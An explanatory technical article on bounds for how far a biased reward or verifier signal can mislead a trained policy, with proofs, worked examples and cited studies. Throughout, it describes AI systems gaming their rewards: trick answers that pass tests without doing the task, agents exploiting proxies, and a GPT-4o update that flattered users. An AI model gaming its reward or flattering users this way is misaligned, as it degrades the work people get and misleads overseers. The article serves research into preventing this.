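# How far a biased oversight signal can mislead a trained policy: the known bounds and what they assume

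## What does it mean to bound the damage from a biased training signal?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces an answer or takes an action, some process scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use this method after first training the model to predict text. The scores come from people who rate answers, models that learn to imitate those ratings, or programs that check answers, and none of these measures exactly what the developers want. There are mathematical bounds on how much harm this mismatch can do. Each bound holds only under some assumption about the mismatch, and some of these assumptions are much more believable than others.

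A *policy* is the rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions or answers. Here it is usually a trained model, and training moves probability from some answers to others. The *base policy* is the policy before optimisation, or some other trusted source of ordinary behaviour, against which change is measured. The *true reward* is the score that would capture what the overseers want. Usually nobody can observe it in full, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) stresses. The *proxy reward* is the score that training uses instead. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, illustrate the difference with a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and earned a high score while losing every race.

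### How a signal becomes a policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure for training a policy on human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that differences in score predict the annotators' picks. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model, proportional to the KL divergence (the average log-ratio between the two policies' probabilities). In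 this last stage, the scores come from the reward model alone, even for answers unlike any that the annotators compared.

The other common route replaces the reward model with a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. It may compare a final number with an answer key or run generated code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization, in *Checking the Checkers*. The policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the verifier scores each 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four passes, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, and the update makes the passing answer more likely and the rest less likely. If all four pass, nothing changes. The calculation is the same when the verifier passes a wrong answer,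 so the method reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Verifiers do make mistakes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and that tests for code are always incomplete.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers one kind of request, and its possible answers fall into three groups. One group is trick answers, such as a program that passes the tests without doing the task.

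| Answer | Probability under the base policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| Trick | 0.001 | 0 | 1.2 |

The base policy's average true reward is 0.900 × 0.5 + 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.549. The proxy is wrong only about the trick answer, which it misjudges by 1.2. That answer comes up once in a thousand, so the proxy's average absolute error is 0.0012. Its correlation with the true reward over the base policy's answers is about 0.97. Most developers would be happy with a reward model that good. An auditor who reads 100 of the base policy's answers has a 90% chance of never seeing the trick answer.

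A policy optimised to maximise the proxy gives the trick answer every time, because that answer has the highest proxy reward, 1.2. Its true reward is 0, so the policy's average error is 1.2. That is a thousand times the earlier figure, even though the proxy hasn't changed, because the policy is now a thousand times as likely to give the one misjudged answer.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse nearly the same situation. In their model, the base policy produces good outputs except with a small probability ε, when it produces one of many bad outputs that the judge overrates by a fixed margin. The judge's average error and average squared error both shrink in proportion to ε. Yet for any ε above zero, the trained policy concentrates on the bad outputs once the optimisation pressure is high enough.

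The proxy-maximising policy is the end point of unlimited optimisation, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies with a single prompt and exact gradients, that wrong rewards on sufficiently improbable answers barely affect the outcome of a run of fixed length. But the probability threshold for these answers shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. The zero in the example is therefore a worst case rather than a forecast, but a bound must still cover it unless its assumptions rule it out.

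### Two things a bound can limit

*Regret* is the true reward of the best available policy minus the true reward of the policy that training produced. In the example, the best policy always gives good answers and earns 1. The base policy earns 0.549, so its regret is 0.451, and the proxy-maximising policy earns 0, so its regret is 1. The alternative measure is the *shortfall against the base policy*, which is the base policy's true reward minus the trained policy's. For the proxy-maximising policy, the shortfall is 0.549.

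Regret measures how much value the overseers fail to gain, and the shortfall measures how much worse off they are than with the base policy. The two always differ by the base policy's own regret (0.451 here), but a cap on one gives a different guarantee from a cap on the other. A theorem that caps regret at 0.6 allows a trained policy worth 0.4, in which case the developers would have done better to skip the training. A theorem that caps the shortfall at zero rules this out, though it still allows a policy that learned nothing.

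*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the second measure to define *reward hacking* as optimising a proxy until the true reward falls below that of the base policy. The definition also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, since a score unrelated to the goal is not a proxy. The threshold is the base policy's reward because a designer who gets something worse could simply have used the base policy. In one example, a few autonomous cars help to regulate simulated traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy there because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. Cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. In the table above, a policy that mixes only good and trick answers counts as reward hacking once the trick's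 share passes 45.1%. Below that it still beats the base policy, even though every step from good answers towards the trick raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also object that regret, which compares an outcome with the optimum, cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. They compare the agent with a world in which nobody deploys it, rather than with a base policy. If the base policy already does damage, a trained policy could outperform it and still leave people worse off than they would be with no system. They also argue that falling below a baseline is too coarse a test for catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase fails it too. To measure severity, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and measure how far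 the outcome has fallen towards it. Most of the known bounds for biased signals limit regret or the shortfall against a base policy, and a small value of either is reassuring only to the extent that the optimal or base policy is itself good.

### "For every true reward in this class"

Since nobody can observe the true reward in full, no theorem can start from its actual values. What a theorem can do is cover every candidate. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ when the true reward is $R$. A *worst-case bound* on the shortfall then reads:

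$$J_R(\pi_{\text{base}}) - J_R(\pi) \le B \quad \text{for every } R \text{ in the class } \mathcal{R}.$$

The class $\mathcal{R}$ contains every true reward the stated assumptions allow, given the proxy. Regret bounds also cover every member of a class. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, define worst-case regret as a policy's largest regret in any environment of a given class.

The example shows how much the bound depends on the class. Suppose the overseers know that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the proxy's average error on base answers is at most 0.0012. The true reward in the table satisfies both conditions, and so does an otherwise identical one in which the "trick" answer is excellent and deserves a 1. The proxy-maximising policy is worthless under the first reward but perfect under the second. Because the class contains both, the only regret bound available for that policy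 is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. To get a better bound, the overseers must either shrink the class, which means assuming more, or choose a policy that does reasonably well under both rewards.

The class is easy to shrink by assumption. For example, assuming that the proxy lies within some small ε of the truth for every answer rules out the first candidate. Everitt and colleagues consider that assumption and set it aside because all their motivating examples violate it. The boat in the lagoon, for instance, has a high observed reward and a true reward near zero. They assume instead that errors affect at most a fixed number of states. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in a ball of limited size around the current judge, and concede that this "typically cannot be verified". If the class has no restrictions, a no-free-lunch theorem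 shows that every policy's guarantee is close to the worst possible. The algebra that leads from the class to the number $B$ is often only a few lines long and rarely in dispute, so it is more useful to examine how $\mathcal{R}$ is described and whether anyone could check that it contains the actual true reward.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

We can restrict the size of the errors or their pattern. Suppose a teacher marking exams occasionally ticks the wrong box. These slips are *random errors* because, given whether the answer is right, nothing else about it affects the chance of a slip. The teacher also marks down untidy handwriting, which is a *systematic error* because it depends on a feature of the answer and recurs wherever that feature does. Finally, the teacher gives long essays high marks regardless of their content, and the students learn to pad. This is an *exploitable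 error*, a systematic error that wrongly rewards something the policy (here, the students) can learn to produce.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic verifier errors and explains how the difference affects training. A verifier's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. One minus the sum of the two rates gives the signal strength J, which governs learning under random errors. Both rates stay constant as the policy changes if the errors are random, but they can change during training if the errors are systematic, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them. An error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date a few hundred steps later.

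Gupta and Joshi give the example of a checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". This error is systematic, but a policy gains nothing from it beyond learning the accepted format. User ratings are more dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early diagnosis that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The evidence is clearer in a less serious case. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to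 the same problem without them in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The models began mentioning goblins more often, including in answers outside that personality. This was harmless, but it arose through the mechanism shown in the table.

A guarantee that holds despite exploitable errors like the trick answer must specify how close the signal has to be to the truth and how closeness is measured. An average error of 0.0012 was not close enough. Closeness on every single answer would be enough, but that condition seems to fail in practice. The guarantee must also specify how far the policy may move. Movement is not harmful in itself, since a policy that turned all its ordinary answers into good ones and left the trick answer at one in a thousand would earn 0.999. The damage came from making one answer a thousand times more likely. Some methods limit such increases by design, including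 quantilization, which picks at random from the base policy's best-scoring answers.

Training can find errors that an auditor misses because it samples far more answers. The auditor who checks 100 answers will probably miss the trick. In their experiments, Egashira and colleagues sample 256 answers at each of 500 training steps, or 128,000 in all. At that volume, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand would turn up about 128 times, even if training never made it more likely.

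## Can anything be guaranteed if nothing is assumed about the errors?

Almost nothing can be guaranteed if the errors can take any form, because every policy then has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible true reward with its opposite.

### The corrupt-reward decision process

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. An agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. Every state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. The new ingredient is a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward of a state into the number the agent sees there:

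$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The proxy reward in state $s$ is $C_s$ applied to the true reward. Where the signal is accurate, $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, so in that state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1.

The agent can base each action on its whole history of states, actions and proxy rewards, but it never observes the true reward $\dot R$. Its only prior information is that its environment belongs to some class. Its regret is now the total over $t$ steps. Assuming nothing about the errors means that the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function.

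### Every reward has a mirror image

Take any environment $\mu$ in this class and build its mirror image $\mu^-$, with the same states and transitions but with

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1-\dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x).$$

The best states are now the worst, and the new corruption function hides the reversal. The class contains $\mu^-$ because it contains everything.

Both environments produce the same proxy reward in every state, since $C^-_s(1-\dot R(s)) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. The agent therefore observes the same things in both and behaves the same way. The true rewards in the two environments sum to 1 at each step, so a policy that earns a total of $G$ over $t$ steps in $\mu$ earns $t-G$ in $\mu^-$.

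Now let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$. The highest total in $\mu^-$ is $t-m$, which goes to the policy that does worst in $\mu$. Adding the policy's two regrets gives

$$(M-G) + \big[(t-m)-(t-G)\big] = M-m.$$

The policy's own total $G$ cancels, so its two regrets add up to $M-m$ whatever it does, and the larger of them is at least half of that. This holds for every $\mu$, including the one with the largest gap $M-m$. That largest gap is the worst-case regret of the worst policy in the class, so every other policy's worst-case regret is at least half as large.

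In the three-answer example, the mirror image keeps the ordinary answer at 0.5 and swaps the good answer's 1 with the trick's 0.

| Policy | Regret under the true reward | Regret under its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.451 | 0.549 |
| Always ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always good | 0 | 1 |
| Always trick | 1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 1, so no policy can push its worse number below 0.5. Always giving the ordinary answer achieves 0.5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar case with two states, only one of which is valuable. An agent that doesn't know which one is valuable can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

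The proof works for any $t$, so more experience doesn't help. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, turns the mirror pair into a game with two buttons, one of which gives a point. A scorekeeper reports the result of each press, and after round 4 the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped results or the scorekeeper has begun to report the opposite of every result, and both explanations fit all later reports. Because the rules state that a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round, an independent record of one later round's actual result settles the question. Without that rule, the record would settle it only for that round.

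Nik Khah also gave such records to Qwen2.5-72B and other language models. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. It caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest one a liar in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed. Evidence that is conclusive in principle is of limited use to a system that misreads it, although a test without reasoning probably understates what current models can do.

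### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues next limit the corruption by assuming that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. A small $q$ rules out the mirror pairs, because a state's signal can be accurate in both environments of a pair only if its true reward is ½. One of the two environments must therefore have corruption in at least half of the states whose true reward is not ½.

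The negative result also assumes an easy environment. The agent can reach any state from any other and stay in any state. High rewards are common, since for every δ at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. This last condition excludes problems in which the only good state is corrupt and looks worthless. The paper acknowledges that agents rarely have this much control outside toy problems, but a negative result is stronger if it holds even under such favorable conditions.

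Two kinds of agent still fail. One maximises the proxy reward it expects. The other is a Bayesian agent that treats the proxy only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects, given its prior beliefs about which environments are likely. For any $q$ of at least 2, there is a class of environments that meets all these conditions and in which both agents' worst-case regret per step approaches

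$$1-\frac{1}{\text{number of risky states}}.$$

For example, suppose ten risky states have proxy rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent can move to any of them in one step. An agent that maximises proxy reward will stay in the state with proxy reward 1.0. In one environment of the class, that state has a true reward of 0.1, the state with proxy reward 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0, and the other eight proxy rewards are accurate. The agent then earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0, a regret of 0.9. With a thousand states and proxy rewards spaced evenly from 0.001 to 1.0, the same swap gives a regret of 0.999, even though 998 of the proxy rewards are accurate.

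Once the Bayesian agent has visited every state, it has seen all the evidence, and its prior determines which state it prefers. This isn't necessarily the state with a proxy reward of 1.0. Whichever state it prefers, the class contains an environment with identical proxy rewards in which that state is worth 0.1. The proof needs a prior that leads to a single preferred state, as almost all priors do.

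Bayesian reasoning is still useful. The theorem concerns the worst environment in the class, but by construction the agent earns the highest average true reward when its environments come from its prior. Anyone who relies on such an agent is therefore relying on the prior. Both agents are also vulnerable because they commit to one state. Quantilization avoids this, and Everitt and colleagues get a better guarantee from it.

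### Is there a proxy that can never mislead?

We could give up on a numerical guarantee and ask only that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *unhackable* if they meet this condition and *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This standard is stricter than the definition of reward hacking used so far, because any reversal counts, even one between two excellent policies.

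Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the proxy omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, it has eight policies, and the proxy never reverses the true order of any two of them. A proxy that counts only the attic does reverse some, since it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

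If the robot can randomize its actions, even the proxy that omits only the kitchen is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic nine times in ten earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The worse policy therefore gets the higher proxy reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The proof is short if policies may depend on the past. Suppose a non-trivial true reward and a non-trivial proxy are unhackable. Then some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of these two policies flips a weighted coin at the start, then follows the best one with probability λ and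 the worst one otherwise. Any other policy $\pi$ has the same true reward as the mixture with some λ = α and the same proxy reward as the mixture with some λ = β. If α were 0.3 and β were 0.5, the mixture with λ = 0.4 would beat $\pi$ on the true reward and lose to it on the proxy, which is a reversal. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Policies that depend only on the current state need a different argument, because they cannot store the result of a coin flipped at the start. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives one based on small changes to a policy. Unless the true reward and the proxy always increase in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. If they increase in the same direction throughout a region, they rank all policies the same way.

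The theorem still applies when the policies are restricted, as long as the remaining set contains an *open* region, roughly one with room to move a little in every direction. The near-optimal policies contain such a region, and so do the nearly deterministic ones. Skalse's later summary on the AI Alignment Forum, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, adds that the policies close enough to a given base policy do too. Keeping a trained model near its base policy therefore doesn't make the proxy unhackable, but it can limit how much true reward is lost. In the three-answer example, a policy that may shift only one percentage point of probability between answers can lose at most 0.01 of true reward.

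For any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, provided the policies' state-action visit counts, viewed as vectors, don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds this condition to the original theorem. One such proxy is the reward reached by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that differed in value first tie. Skalse concedes in a summary that this proxy may be almost the same as the true reward and is unlikely to help in practice.

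Language models fit neither case neatly. They have far more possible inputs than adjustable weights, so the policies that training can reach form an infinite set that contains no open region. Skalse and colleagues give only two examples of such sets, one with an unhackable proxy and one without.

### Are these results trivial?

One objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that it seems to have no bearing on real training, because it allows for a reward signal that is inverted in every state, which nobody expects. Everitt and colleagues call the result "not surprising", because if every corruption function is allowed, nothing connects the proxy reward to the true reward.

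Unhackability has been criticised on similar grounds. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues, who introduced it, call it "arguably too strict". Suppose a proxy is accurate except that it gives the ordinary answer 0.6 instead of 0.5. It ranks all three answers correctly, and the policy that maximises it always gives good answers. It is still hackable, because it misranks a mixture of 55% good and 45% trick answers. The mixture scores 0.55 on both the true reward and the proxy, so it is truly better than always giving the ordinary answer (0.5), but the proxy ranks it lower (0.55 against 0.6). Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking.

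So neither theorem predicts what a training run will do, and neither do the no-free-lunch theorems for ordinary machine learning, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reviews. If a learner starts with no preference among all possible ways to label a set of inputs, it can't infer anything about the remaining labels from those it has seen. The usual conclusion is that learners need some prior preference among hypotheses, and the standard choice is to prefer simple ones.

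A preference for simple explanations helps less when inferring rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study the related problem of inferring what people want from what they do. The same behaviour fits a person who pursues a goal fairly competently and a person who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. The second description is hardly longer than the first, and observing more behaviour can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to make assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation can't supply.

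Developers know that most entries in an answer key are right, so they can reasonably rule out total inversion. But ruling it out helps little, because the environment that defeats both of Everitt and colleagues' agents has only two wrong signals in a thousand, which is a plausible error rate. Simple omissions also cause trouble, as in the example of the robot's kitchen. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves from five axioms that an optimised agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. This conclusion is weaker than near-maximal regret, but it doesn't require any unusual corruption.

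The proofs show that a useful assumption must exclude rival rewards that fit the same observations but favour different behaviour, or at least limit how much those rewards differ. One option is to cap the number of corrupt states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar states while corrupt rewards differ sharply from those around them, so an algorithm can find the corrupt states and replace their rewards with cautious estimates. In a small grid world, an agent trained on the corrupt signal earned an average true reward of 48. With the correction it earned 64, as much as an agent trained on the true reward, although it needed 1.8 times as many episodes. Someone must supply a good measure of similarity, and the method would miss an error that grows gradually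 across a family of similar states.

Even a good assumption about the errors usually fails to rule out some other true rewards that would fit the same feedback. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) assumes a limit on the total error in the feedback, then constructs two indistinguishable cases that force a regret of about the size of that limit. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) instead limits the average error to ε and uses a number $C$ to measure how poorly the data cover what the policy may do. It proves that any learner still has a regret of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ under some true reward.

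## What follows if the signal is close to the truth everywhere?

A simple way to exclude rival rewards is to assume that the proxy is always close to the true reward. If the two differ by at most $e$ for every action in every state, the policy that maximises the proxy loses at most $2e$ per step compared with the best policy.

To see why, write $\hat R$ for the proxy, $\pi^*$ for the best policy under the true reward $R$, and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that maximises the proxy. A policy's reward per step is an average over the states and actions it visits, so replacing one reward by the other changes that average by at most $e$. Therefore

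$$J_R(\pi^*) \le J_{\hat R}(\pi^*) + e \le J_{\hat R}(\hat\pi) + e \le J_R(\hat\pi) + 2e.$$

The first and last inequalities use the closeness assumption. The middle one holds because no policy has a higher proxy reward than $\hat\pi$. In many problems, the total reward is a sum over time in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The errors then add up to at most $e(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = e/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound becomes $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $200e$.

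The same argument works with the base policy in place of $\pi^*$. Any policy whose proxy reward per step exceeds the base policy's by more than $2e$ also has a higher true reward than the base policy, whether or not it is optimal.

In the three-answer example, the proxy overrates the trick answer by 1.2, so $e = 1.2$ and the bound allows a regret of 2.4. Regret can't exceed 1 there, so the bound rules nothing out. It becomes informative only when $e$ is below 0.5, and it guarantees an improvement on the base policy, whose regret is 0.451, only when $e$ is below about 0.225. The bound can't be tightened much. If the proxy scored good answers 0.49 and trick answers 0.51, $e$ would be 0.51 and the bound would allow a regret of 1.02. The proxy-maximising policy would then give the trick answer every time and have a regret of 1.

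### Why one overestimate is enough

The $2e$ bound treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a sharper bound that separates them. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of an option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its proxy value. Let $x^*$ be the truly best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest proxy value. Then, for a finite set of options,

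$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \min_x\Big(\big[f(x^*)-f(x)\big] + \big[f(x)-\hat f(x)\big]\Big) + \max_x\Big(\hat f(x)-f(x)\Big).$$

The minimum is small if there is at least one nearly optimal option that the proxy doesn't underrate by much. The maximum is the largest overestimate anywhere, so it is small only if the proxy doesn't overrate any option by much. Setting $x = x^*$ in the first term gives the $2e$ bound again.

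In the example, the expression inside the minimum is 0 for the good answer, 0.5 for the ordinary one and −0.2 for the trick. The minimum is therefore −0.2, and the largest overestimate is 1.2. Their sum, 1, is exactly the regret of the policy that maximises the proxy.

If the proxy instead underrates the trick answer by 1.2, nothing is lost, because the policy gives good answers anyway. Even if the proxy underrates the good answer by 1.2, the policy gives ordinary answers and its regret is 0.5. If there were a second kind of good answer with an accurate score, the regret would be zero. An underestimate makes the policy pass over an option, so the regret is only the difference between that option and the next best one, whereas an overestimate draws the policy towards the option that the proxy has misjudged.

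Overestimates can do this damage even when no individual score is biased. Buckman and colleagues give an example with 1,000 actions, each of which pays 1 or 0. The first pays 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others with probability 0.01. The data contain 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. The first action's average will almost certainly be slightly below 1. About ten of the other 999 will have paid 1 on their single trial, so their averages are exactly 1. The action with the highest average is therefore almost always one with an expected payoff of 0.01.

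The example is contrived, but they argue that most real tasks resemble it. There are many bad policies and few good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them, so a search over all policies is likely to find one that is both bad and overrated. The usual remedy is to act on cautious estimates, which is the idea behind pessimistic training.

If the location of an error matters this much, the assumed limit on errors could vary by location. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) makes such an assumption for bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and observes its reward. An earlier lower bound shows that if the learner's model of the rewards can be wrong by $\varepsilon$ anywhere, total regret can keep growing by about $\varepsilon$ per round. The paper instead permits an error at each action proportional to how far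 that action falls short of the best one. When the permitted error is smaller than the shortfall, no inferior action can appear better than the best one. The proxy in the running example narrowly violates this condition, since the trick answer falls short by 1 and the error is 1.2. An error of 0.9 would have been harmless, although the $2e$ bound would still have been useless.

### Large differences that don't matter

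A more basic defect of $e$ is that it changes when scores are shifted or rescaled, even if the ranking of policies stays the same. Subtracting 0.6 from every proxy score in the example reduces the largest error from 1.2 to 0.6, but no policy changes rank. Multiplying a perfect proxy's scores by ten gives the good answer an error of 9, so the bound allows a regret of 18, although the actual regret is zero. Conversely, if all true rewards are tiny, a proxy that reverses every one of them has a tiny $e$. The $2e$ bound is still correct, but it doesn't show that the policy loses everything there was to gain.

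When actions have consequences over time, another harmless change is *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no policy can influence.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, illustrate this with an agent that can go from a start to a goal directly or by a detour. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the proxy adds 90 points for entering the detour and deducts 100 for leaving it. The deduction comes one step later, so it counts as 90 at the start and cancels the added points. The agent has no new reason to prefer either route, even though the proxy is now wrong by 100 in one place. But the cancellation depends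 on the discount factor. At 0.8, the deduction counts as only 80, and the same change favours the detour by 10 points.

When the reward depends on where an action leads, a third harmless change is to redistribute reward among the possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, if an action has two equally likely outcomes, a reward of 1 for each is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other. Combinations of potential shaping, this redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes that preserve the order of all policies, so a sensible measure of closeness should ignore these changes and no others.

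### Building a better distance

In *STARC*, Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) construct such measures in three steps. The first, *canonicalisation*, replaces each reward function with a standard version shared by all reward functions that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to fix any policy, such as choosing actions at random, and measure each action against what that policy would earn from the same state. The second step divides the result by its size to remove differences of scale. The third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

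For a single decision, canonicalisation can simply subtract the average score over the possible answers. For the running example, this gives:

| Answer | True reward minus average | Divided by size | Proxy minus average | Divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.78 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Trick | −0.5 | −0.71 | 0.3 | 0.59 |

"Size" here means the length of the column, viewed as an arrow in three dimensions. After the second step both arrows have length 1, so only their directions differ. Half the distance between their tips is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies identically, 0.71 if the arrows are at right angles, and 1 if the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. For the true reward and the proxy it is 0.80, with an angle of 106° between them, so this proxy is closer to the reverse of the true reward than to the true reward. Its correlation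 with the true reward on the base policy's answers was still 0.97, because the base policy hardly ever gives the trick answer, while the table counts each kind of answer equally.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every such distance $d$ bounds regret from above. For each environment there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the proxy ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as policy $\pi_1$,

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R,\hat R).$$

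The bracket on the right is the full range of true reward, so the theorem limits the share of that range that can be lost by trusting the proxy's ranking. The left side is regret if $\pi_1$ is the optimal policy, and the shortfall if $\pi_1$ is the base policy.

There is also a matching lower bound. For a second constant $L$ above zero, there is always some pair of policies for which the loss from following the proxy's ranking is at least $L$ times the range times the distance. So if the distance is large, the proxy ranks some policy at least as high as a considerably better one, although training need not find the worse policy. Together, the two bounds mean that a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance that satisfies both bounds agrees with these distances up to constant factors.

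The constants depend on the environment, though. Suppose the example has 1,000 distinct answers, of which 900 are ordinary, 99 are good and one is the trick. The angle shrinks to about 14° and the distance to 0.13, but the policy that maximises the proxy still gives the trick answer and loses the whole range, so $U$ must be at least 8. With a million answers, still one trick and the rest in similar proportions, the distance is about 0.004 and $U$ must be at least 250. A language model has far more possible answers than that. We can keep the constant small by measuring the largest difference between the standardised rewards instead of the length of the difference, but that again requires the rewards to be close on every answer.

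In practice, these distances track regret. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for one of their distances and 0.78 for EPIC, an earlier measure that ignores potential shaping but not redistribution. Estimating the distance from samples is harder. In a simulated robot-arm task, they compared a reward with a potential-shaped copy of itself, which should give a distance of 0. On a scale from 0 to 2, the estimate was 0.90, while the estimate for the exact opposite of the reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order but were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) develops a related distance for data that cover few of the possible transitions, but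 its regret bound applies only to optimal policies.

### Stopping before the decline

A developer can also use an angle to decide when to stop training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from a geometric explanation of how proxies fail. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When this happens in reinforcement learning, the true reward typically rises with the proxy at first and then falls.

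A policy's *occupancy measure* is a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, usually with less weight on later steps. We can treat this list as a point in space. The policy's reward is the sum of each frequency times the corresponding reward, so a reward function defines a direction in this space, and policies whose points lie further in that direction get more reward. The points for all possible policies form a shape with flat faces. In the three-answer example, the shape is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer.

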